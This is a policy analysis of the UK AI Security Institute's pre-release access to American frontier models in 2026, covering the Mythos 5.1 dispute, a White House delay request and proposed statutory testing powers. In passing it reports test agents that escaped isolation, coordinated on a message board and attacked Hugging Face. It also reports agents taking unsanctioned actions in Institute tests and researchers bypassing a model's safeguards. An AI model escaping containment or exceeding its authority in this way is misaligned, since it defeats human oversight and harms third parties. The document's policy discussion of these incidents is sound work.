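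The number of published tests doesn't show whether the Institute tests all frontier models early or only some of them. Suppose developers release ten models in a year, and the Institute tests five early and publishes results for four. The public record would look the same if it had tested all ten and published results for the same four.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the Institute does not publish all its work. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models but had published separate reports on only a few of them, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of tests to show general trends. Some of the gaps in the table therefore likely reflect early tests that the Institute kept confidential.

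To show how often developers refuse access, the government would have to list the models that the Institute requested but did not get, because publishing more test results would not show this. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for such a list in May 2024.

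## When Washington asked developers to wait, September and October 2026

The Institute reportedly did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 either, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. By 9 September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the Institute while giving access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only weeks earlier, Narayan had said that the Institute had access to almost every frontier model before deployment.

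### A model for American organisations only

Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 and restricted it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for approved partners. The company announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

The Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the narrow release meant it could not test the model afterwards even as an ordinary customer. The restriction also reduced the immediate danger, because British criminals could not sign up either. But the Institute lost early knowledge of what such models could do, which it would need before a rival or a thief made something similar widely available.

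ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of testing before a release, but ITPro overlooked Claude 3 in March 2024. Still, Anthropic seems to have cooperated well in the months before September. Westminster Brief reported that a minister told the Lords on 16 June that the Institute had examined Mythos and Fable before their release, which very few other bodies had been able to do. Fable 5 was the general-use version of Anthropic's newest model, and Mythos 5 was the restricted version.

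Anthropic had good reason that summer to avoid another quarrel with Washington. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it carry out cyber security tasks it should have refused. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same.

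Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they discussed the British testers. But Anthropic had just promised to coordinate on future models, so it was unlikely to send the next one to a foreign government without asking Washington first.

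Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the request of the Trump administration, but nobody had confirmed this, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report. A government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared a new trend in which the Institute would stop receiving the most advanced models. In August, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of that kind of risk.

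Ministers said much less in public. At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the Financial Times report. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In the answer LBC quoted, he did not address the missing model.

MPs also had trouble questioning the Institute directly. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and received no answer until that week. The Institute then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne's letter, which UK Parliament published, does not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete later acknowledged in his own letter that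 the Institute lacked access to the model, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed instead to OpenAI, saying that the Institute had tested the company's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, just the week before, ahead of its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore treated the Institute differently within days of each other. The American government may already have finished its own tests of Astra, or it may not yet have asked OpenAI to wait. Anthropic may also have been more careful because of its July agreement.

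### The request from the White House

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the Institute until American agencies had tested them. The next day, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

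Reports differ slightly on Washington's reason for the request. According to Stan's summary of Politico's report, Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Bloomberg wrote that the administration wanted the models themselves to be secure.

Concern about a model's ability to find weaknesses in software is a better argument for delay than concern about flaws in the model itself. A model that is good at finding such weaknesses threatens any network whose owners have not yet repaired it, and every extra organisation that holds the model adds to the risk of a leak or misuse. The American government might therefore want a few weeks to fix its own systems before even a close ally got the model. If the worry was about flaws in the model, it made little sense to exclude the Institute, whose job is to find them.

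A senior administration official also told Politico that the request applied "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Institute's early access to Astra, Fable and the first Mythos models, unless American agencies had tested those first. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

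The White House was asking only for a delay, but a delay can use up most of the time available for a test. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before its planned launch. If both governments test at once, each has four weeks. If the Americans go first and take three, the Institute has one. If the American review ends on launch day, the Institute gets no access before launch, even though nobody has refused it.

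The British government did not protest in public. In a statement that Bloomberg quoted on 25 September, it said that the Institute "continues to work closely" with the American government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials played down the effect of the request. The statement did not repeat the Cabinet Office's promise of 9 September that Britain would "continue to test the most advanced models".

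On 22 September, Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York, where he was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between countries and arguing that the Institute should have a leading role in AI safety. Two days later, it emerged that the White House did not want the Institute to see new American models first.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the day of that meeting, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models and described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company confirmed this to him. The other accounts refer only to "new" models, which could mean models not yet released. All three models were already out when Politico published its report, so the Institute could no longer test them before release.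 It is not established whether the Institute had access to any of them before they were released.

It is also unclear whether the White House approached other developers. The reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, though some presented the two companies only as examples. Google DeepMind's non-binding promise of priority access would not have stopped its American parent company from agreeing to a similar request.

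### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. According to Reuters' summary of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the Institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

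Narayan confirmed the change in a speech in London the next day. He said the government had worked closely with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Access had lapsed in at least one case, so ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* more accurately described the Institute as having access "once again".

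The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The White House may also have had its own reasons. Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters described the reversal as part of a softer approach to international safety work. Some British politicians were then pressing Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly, but neither Narayan's account nor the Telegraph's, as other outlets relayed it, mentions a threat to legislate.

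The permission Narayan had secured allowed developers to share their models without offending their own government, but placed them under no new obligation to do so. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that the Institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, he did not say whether that included Mythos 5.1, which was by then almost six weeks old.

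Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. However, if the American request was also the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, the interruption had begun by 1 September and lasted at least 40 days for Anthropic. It may have been much shorter for OpenAI, because the Institute had tested Astra at the start of September.

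| Claim | First reported by | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times | De Zoete, in a letter |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of an American request | Financial Times, as a suspicion among officials | Nobody on the record |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Politico | An unnamed British official; an unnamed American official defended the policy |
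| The request covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Kelly | Neither company |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Narayan |

Outlets stated the second claim with more certainty as they repeated it. By 12 October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated as fact that the American move had led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. This is the most likely explanation, given the July agreement and the American official's description of the policy, but Anthropic had not said so. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the US government.

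Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of November and pressed them on their own research and the pace of progress. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention any new guarantee of access in its account of the calls.

### Would a British duty have protected access?

The earlier disputes over access concerned what developers were willing to do. In September 2026, however, there was little sign that OpenAI or Anthropic had lost interest in working with the Institute. OpenAI had just given it Astra, and Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to extend access to international partners. Access failed, at least from 24 September and probably earlier, because Washington asked the companies to wait. The companies had their own reasons to cooperate with the Institute, such as free expert testing or a better reputation, but their relationship with Washington mattered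 more to them.

The White House did not need a testing law to get developers to wait. Trump's executive order of 2 June had asked for a voluntary scheme under which companies would show their models to the American government before release. As far as the reports show, the request in September was not a legal order either. But in June the administration had used export controls, which were not designed for that purpose, to shut down a major product within hours. Anthropic had good reason to think it might do so again. Britain had promised a bill for two years without publishing one, so ignoring British wishes carried no comparable risk. On this evidence, a government's threat can work without a specific law if companies have already seen that government act.

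On one reading, a British duty would have protected the Institute's access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British law. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models.

Under the voluntary arrangement, Anthropic could agree to an American request without breaking any British law. If the law had required companies to submit models before release, agreeing would have meant a penalty in Britain, giving them a respectable reason to decline. The White House would then have had to choose between issuing a formal order to keep a close ally's testers away and raising the matter with British ministers. The two governments did end up talking, but only after the Institute had missed at least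 one model.

The second reading is that a legal duty would have subjected the companies to conflicting demands from two governments, with worse results for Britain. If Washington had turned its request into an order, a developer could not have obeyed both countries' laws, and an American company would almost certainly have obeyed American law. The suspension in June lasted nineteen days, about 5 per cent of a year, so if sales were spread evenly, Anthropic lost roughly that share of Fable 5's annual sales worldwide. A British fine would have had to be very large to outweigh the risk of another shutdown.

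If British law had required testing before a model went on sale in Britain, a developer caught in this way would also have found it easier to keep the model off the British market than to pay. The MPs acknowledged in the same report that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" when Burnham was in New York, and he might have taken a British claim to legal authority over unreleased American models as a provocation.

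The first reading fits September better, because the White House only made a request. The second would have fitted June, when it gave an order. A duty would therefore have helped against informal pressure, but probably not against a determined American government. It would still have some value, because a government that has to issue a formal order must take responsibility for it, which it can largely avoid by making a quiet request.

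A British duty might not have covered the best-documented case of lost access. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a law on models offered to British users would not have applied to it. Parliament could have written a wider duty covering any frontier model from a company doing business in the country, wherever the company released it. That would have claimed much more authority over American technology than anything Kyle had described in 2024, and would have been more likely to provoke an order from Washington that the duty could not override.

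Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded instead that the Institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help British AI-testing firms become trusted suppliers, partly by building on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. They also suggest researching how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The Institute could do most of this during another American review, but it would still have to wait to find out what the newest model could do.

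## The renewed push for a law, August to December 2026

Some peers already wanted compulsory powers before Washington interrupted the voluntary system. On 16 June one told the Lords that the Institute had found ways round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government had advised companies about the risks.

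In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and 700 of them carried out the attack. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found similar incidents, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan said in August that the government would consider forcing developers to submit models for testing if it needed to.

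A duty to submit models before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. To deal with that danger, a law would also have to cover how developers train and test their models. Only some of the proposals that followed do this.

### Peers' amendments to the cyber bill

Peers had no AI bill to amend, so they tabled amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which require energy and water companies and some digital businesses to protect their computer systems. The amendments tabled by late August are in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

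Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits as an independent peer, tabled three amendments about the Institute. One, to clause 8, concerns "relevant digital service providers", a category that includes search engines. Any such provider that relied on an AI product in the UK would have to follow the Institute's guidance, as well as the data protection regulator's, when managing risks to its systems.

This would have given the Institute's advice legal force for the first time, but only over developers' customers. It might still have put some pressure on developers. If the guidance had warned against untested models, a British search company would have had a reason to ask its supplier for proof of testing.

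Baroness Kidron went much further. Under her "red lines" clause, which Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Harding also signed, the Institute would have to assess and approve an AI product before anyone made it available in Britain. The developer would have to demonstrate that the product was not capable of, among other things:

- evading human oversight or resisting shutdown
- copying or improving itself in ways that put data at risk
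- carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, or greatly speeding them up
- helping hostile groups to develop weapons of mass destruction for such attacks
- deceiving or manipulating people at scale

Leading models might already fail the test in Kidron's clause. Mythos Preview had completed the Institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network in April, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it couldn't speed up a real one. The same ability is useful to defenders. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reported that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. The clause would test what a model can do, regardless of whether its safeguards keep that ability from attackers, so it could keep useful models out of Britain along with dangerous ones.

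The clause would also apply only to AI products that count as relevant digital services. Kidron tabled a separate amendment to add AI products to that definition, and said she was probing what the bill already covered.

Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed giving the Institute powers to set safety standards for frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers' practices, and require a company to fix, restrict or suspend a system that did not meet the standards. Ministers would define "frontier" in regulations, using training computation, capability or other criteria. They would also have to provide for appeals and enforcement.

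The Institute could use these powers only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. That condition is partly circular, because the Institute might need to inspect a new model to learn whether it posed such a risk. The Institute could avoid this problem if the regulations let it rely on the developer's own results or on tests of an earlier model. In these clauses, neither Kidron nor Clement-Jones proposed making the Institute independent of ministers.

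Another clause, which Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding brought to the Lords, deals with emergency shutdowns of AI systems available to large numbers of people in Britain or to essential services. An operator that failed to prepare for a shutdown, for example by not installing the necessary equipment, could face a fine or up to two years in prison. The clause is similar to one that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed in May, which would have let ministers shut down data centres or the AI systems in them if they posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs supported him but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

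Peers tabled these amendments for Grand Committee, a Lords stage with no votes, where a single objection stops a change. The government could therefore block any of them there, but their sponsors could bring them back later.

### The government's own clause

The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

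Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much stronger measure, a government clause from about the same time. She wrote that it would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could also require developers to run tests, and sanction those that refused. The clause would work through the bill's rules on "critical suppliers", so if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the bill's scope.

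The two accounts probably describe the same amendment. They are compatible because a power to investigate incidents could include inspections and tests. Smith, who opposed the clause, had reason to stress its breadth, and the government had reason to make it sound modest.

If Smith is right, ministers had come closer to the compulsion Kyle promised in 2024 than at any time since. But Kyle had described a standing duty on the developers of the most powerful models, while this would be a power ministers could choose to use to protect essential services. Much would also depend on regulations that did not yet exist.

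Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. The bill was still unfinished on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office announced another amendment, committing the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

### Two committees and a proposed ban

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a much wider law. It argued that existing British law mostly deals with AI once it is in use, which leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, no regulator can test a system before release or block its release.

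The committee wants duties that become stricter as the risk rises. Some uses would be illegal, perhaps including subliminal techniques, and systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee cited the OpenAI incident in July as evidence that AI can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. It was also concerned with everyday matters, such as whether people know that AI helped make a decision about them and how they can challenge it.

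The proposal would affect every hospital, bank and employer that uses AI, which makes it as politically difficult as the comprehensive bill that ministers failed to deliver in 2025.

*Guardrails for Growth*, published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focuses more on dangerous systems. The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session. They propose a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a release. Its powers could therefore have applied to the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack. A material change to a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

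The committee also wants protection for whistleblowers. Former employees told it that contracts and financial penalties could discourage staff from raising concerns. Such protection would make compulsory testing more effective, because staff could more safely tell a regulator about models it would otherwise not know to request.

The MPs argued that safeguards would give small businesses the confidence to adopt AI, which they estimated could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This is a useful answer to ministers who see regulation as a threat to growth, but the estimate is for the effect of AI, not of the safeguards.

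Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Its second reading, the first debate on its principle, was due on 13 November. ControlAI, the campaign group behind his shutdown amendment, has published a draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prevent the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom" and create powers to monitor and restrict it.

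The table leaves out Sobel's bill because its main purpose is to ban a future technology, not to get testers access to current models.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Duty to give access | Who tests | Power to stop a release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarassenko's clause 8 amendment | Digital businesses that rely on AI | None | Nobody; the Institute gives guidance | None | Existing fines for breaking the NIS Regulations |
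| Kidron's red lines | AI products that count as relevant digital services | Yes, in effect, before release in Britain | The Institute | Yes, in Britain | None in the clause |
| Clement-Jones's powers for the Institute | Frontier systems, as ministers define them | Inspection where there is a material risk | The Institute | Yes, by restricting or suspending a system | Left to regulations |
| Shutdown powers | Data centres and widely used AI systems | None | Nobody | Only by shutdown in an emergency | Fine or up to two years in prison |
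| Government clause, according to Smith | Developers that supply essential services | Yes, on demand | The government and developers | Not mentioned | Sanctions |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | AI in general, according to risk | Approval in advance for high-risk systems | Not specified | Yes, by refusing approval | Sanctions from a new regulator |
| *Guardrails for Growth* | Designated high-risk systems | "Meaningful access" | Independent evaluators | Yes, for a new regulator | New liability rules and offences, still to be designed |

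### A model that is not for sale in Britain

The Mythos 5.1 episode is a good test for these designs. Suppose an American company finishes a powerful model and withholds it from the Institute at the White House's request. The company offers the model only to American organisations, but British energy companies use one of its older products.

Under Kidron's clause, the company would have no duty to the Institute, because the duty applies only before a product becomes available in the UK. If the company launched in Britain six months later, the Institute would have to approve the model first, but American customers would already have been using it for those six months. Tarassenko's amendment would not apply either, since no British business would rely on the new model, and the shutdown powers would apply only in an emergency.

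Clement-Jones's clause might apply to a model that is not sold in Britain. His definition of a frontier system does not depend on where the model is sold, and a model that can break into networks could threaten British power stations from a computer in Texas. However, courts presume that an Act applies only within the UK unless Parliament makes a wider reach clear. Even if they accepted the wider reading, the clause's only remedy is to correct, restrict or suspend the system, which nobody in Britain would be using. The Institute would need a further sanction, such as a fine on the company's British subsidiary, and ministers would have to create it through regulations.

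On Smith's description, the government clause would probably reach furthest. The older product could make the company a critical supplier, wherever it was based, and ministers could then demand information or tests and punish a refusal. The company would argue that the power covers only what it supplies to British essential services, which would exclude the new model. Whether ministers could demand information about the new model, or tests of it, would depend on whether the power applied to the company or to the product.

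Ministers might have a less direct way to put pressure on an AI company that refused to share a new model. Separate government amendments to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let them order operators of essential services not to use a particular supplier's products, even if the supplier was foreign. The company could then lose its British energy customers. But ministers would have to show that using its older product created a national security risk and that the order was proportionate. The company's refusal to share the new model would be weak evidence of that.

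The human rights committee's proposals would probably not cover the model, since they are meant to protect people in Britain from systems used there. The duty in *Guardrails for Growth* to give "independent evaluators" access could apply if ministers designated the model as high-risk, and the new regulator would enforce it. But if American government testers counted as independent, the company could comply by giving them the model and still refuse the Institute, so a law would have to name the Institute to guarantee its access.

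Sobel's bill would not help either, if it followed the ControlAI draft, because the company would have developed the model outside the United Kingdom.

### Objections to compulsory testing

The main practical objection is still that the Institute would lose developers' goodwill, and the extra help that comes with it, if testing were compulsory. But even with that goodwill, the Institute has not always had much influence over what happens after a test. If the peer's account of Fable 5 and Mythos in June was accurate, Anthropic cooperated with testing and then launched a model despite weaknesses the testers had found. Developers could still volunteer more help than a legal minimum required.

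Parliament could deal with the conflict between British and American law by giving companies a defence if a foreign government had formally ordered them, not just quietly asked them, to withhold a model. The company would have to show the order to British ministers, who could then raise it with Washington. Companies would not have to break one country's law to obey the other's, but in the hardest cases the Institute would still not get the model.

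Smith's strongest objection is that companies might delay products in Britain or keep them out altogether. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain had no law on frontier models. If the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between the two figures, it would have affected about one release in 25.

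The estimate is rough because the EU also has other rules for technology companies, and companies could more easily skip Britain's smaller market. Still, a duty that companies could meet with a month of testing would probably cause fewer delays than Kidron's clause, under which a model might never gain approval. The difference would also matter to defenders. Smith points out that OpenAI's tools had recently found a weakness in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites.

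The proposals differ most over whether the Institute should regulate models as well as test them, an argument that began in 2024. Kidron would have the Institute both test models and approve them. If it approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, it would have a strong incentive to defend its test, and after one such failure it might reject almost every model. Clement-Jones would make the Institute responsible for standards, inspections and enforcement, which creates much the same problem.

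The separate regulator proposed by MPs would avoid most of this problem, because the Institute could report a weakness without also having to decide whether a company could release its product. But the regulator would need its own experts to judge the Institute's evidence, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The two bodies would also have to agree quickly in an emergency.

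The Institute has not always contained dangerous agents itself. In its July 2026 tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions and exceeded their authority in up to 16 per cent of tests. A developer could therefore reasonably hesitate to give the Institute its most capable model.

However, developers had the same problem, and refusing outside tests does not make a model safe in its developer's laboratory. The better response is to put duties on the Institute as well. If Parliament removes developers' freedom to decline a test, it should also require independent inspections of the Institute's testing systems and require the Institute to report its own failures. None of the peers' clauses described above contains either requirement.

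### What developers asked for

Some developers also wanted legislation. Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. As an American company, OpenAI presumably meant American law and was not offering to accept British powers over its models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

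These principles are close to those in *Guardrails for Growth*, and the measures on pace go beyond anything Labour planned in 2024. But "independent evaluators" could mean private firms that a developer chooses and pays. A developer can also support outside evaluation in general while withholding a particular model from a particular government, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.1 two months earlier.

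Developers had a commercial reason to want rules that bound everyone, because a company that delays a release for testing loses customers to rivals that do not. This suggests they would more readily accept a law that applied to all their competitors, including those in China, than one that applied only in Britain.

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, the Associated Press reported. At least one leading company could therefore accept a six-week delay when it chose the timing and the reason, but a delay imposed by a foreign government just before a launch would be harder to accept.

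### The government's answer

In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a new international treaty on superintelligence. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain's security institute was the best funded in the world and worked closely with industry, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material may face a civil claim from the copyright owner, but training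 a model is not a crime in itself. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) sets out both arguments.

Copyright law also does little about training abroad. Breese describes how Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would not stop an American company from building superintelligence in America and selling access to it in Britain.

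His written statement of 12 October was more cautious about the industry. He told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government would also draw up plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents and explore how British hardware could help verify developers' claims about their systems.

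Narayan said ministers were considering changes to the cyber bill, such as provisions for identifying and reporting near misses. Baroness Harding had already tabled a clause that would require essential services and their critical suppliers to report near misses within 72 hours. Narayan did not propose a duty on developers to give the Institute access to their models for testing, although he had spent the previous weeks trying to recover that access from Washington.

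The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November. It emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The reply did not answer the committee's main complaint that those regulators could not test a model or prevent its release.

Nine days later, on 29 November, the Institute's directors sent Burnham a letter with a more alarming assessment. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up. They did not know whether AI would eventually build better AI without people. They believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that on 30 November Burnham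 read these passages to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees.

He also told the MPs that the speed and nature of a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions indicated that the attackers had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His government's Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

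Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that governments should first agree on common international principles. Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. The compact would cover human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. He acknowledged that the cyber bill did not fully deal with the problem.

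There is a good case for international rules, because Britain does not control the companies or computers that matter most. But the Trump administration had little interest in such rules. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the developers whose models the Institute wants to test.

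Britain could work on a national law while it sought an international agreement. Twelve days before Burnham's evidence, *Guardrails for Growth*, a paper by MPs, had called for international cooperation on access to models but warned that the search for an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. A British duty might help the negotiations, since other governments could see how it worked and copy it.

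The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027. If ministers waited until then to introduce a bill, and it took a year to pass, as Donelan estimated in 2023, it would become law at the end of 2028, more than four years after Labour's manifesto. Burnham accepted that the technology might force governments to act before the summit, but he gave no timetable for a British bill.

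## Did the prospect of a law keep developers cooperating?

Burnham's evidence to MPs gave developers no date for a British law. If they had been giving the Institute their models mainly to prevent one, ministers should expect access to get worse. The lack of a bill matters less to the Institute's daily work if developers had other motives, though it may still matter when those motives are not enough to keep them cooperating.

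### When a threat of legislation works

A legislative threat is a government's credible signal that it will legislate if firms do not act voluntarily. Guy Halfteck's working paper *Legislative Threats* (2006) treats this as a game in which lawmakers demand that companies change their conduct and threaten them with a law they would dislike. By implication, lawmakers also promise to drop the law if the companies comply. Halfteck considers three things that could make a threat believable: an earlier commitment, a reputation for following through, and emotional motives, which might include anger with an industry. The published version (Halfteck 2008) uses ten case studies, including ones on executive pay, money laundering and air pollution from cars.

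For a developer deciding whether to hand over a model, the threat has to meet four conditions:

- the developer believes that the government will carry it out
- the law is near enough to affect decisions now
- the law would cost the developer more than cooperating does
- cooperating makes the law less likely, or milder

A simple calculation shows how demanding the last two conditions are. Call the cost of voluntary testing *c*, and the extra burden of a law, such as paperwork and penalties, *e*. Let *r* be the chance of a law if the developer refuses to cooperate, and *k* the chance if it cooperates. Cooperating then costs *c* + *ke* on average, and refusing costs *r*(*c* + *e*). Fear of the law is enough to justify cooperating only if:

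(1 − *r*) × *c* < (*r* − *k*) × *e*

Suppose that refusing makes a law 60 per cent likely, and cooperating reduces this to 20 per cent. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the law's extra burden, *e*, is greater than the burden of voluntary testing, which would make the law more than twice as burdensome as the voluntary arrangement. If the law only made existing practice compulsory, *e* would be close to zero and a developer would do better to refuse, because at worst it would have to do later what it could have done straight away.

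Kyle's plan came close to this case. He promised not to toughen existing arrangements, which kept *e* small, and he planned to legislate whether or not companies cooperated, so cooperating did little to change the odds of a law. The bill was therefore a weak threat even in autumn 2024, when ministers sounded most certain about it.

The prospect of a law still gave developers some reason to cooperate. They might have highly valued the freedom to refuse an awkward request later, which a legal duty would have taken away. Cooperating also gave them a chance to shape the bill, since officials would probably have based any testing duty on what already worked.

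By contrast, under the Conservatives' February 2024 conditions for legislating, developers could hope to avoid a law by cooperating. But the incentive was weak because a law was neither near nor certain.

The Institute's confidentiality weakened both threats. A law would bind every frontier developer, so each would benefit if the others' cooperation averted it, and might be tempted not to cooperate itself. A handful of companies could put pressure on one another if they knew who had refused, but ministers would not name the companies that withheld models.

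Britain also had less leverage over developers than its larger partners. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that it lacked the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Ignoring a British law would be expensive for London-based Google DeepMind, but much less so for a developer with few British staff and customers.

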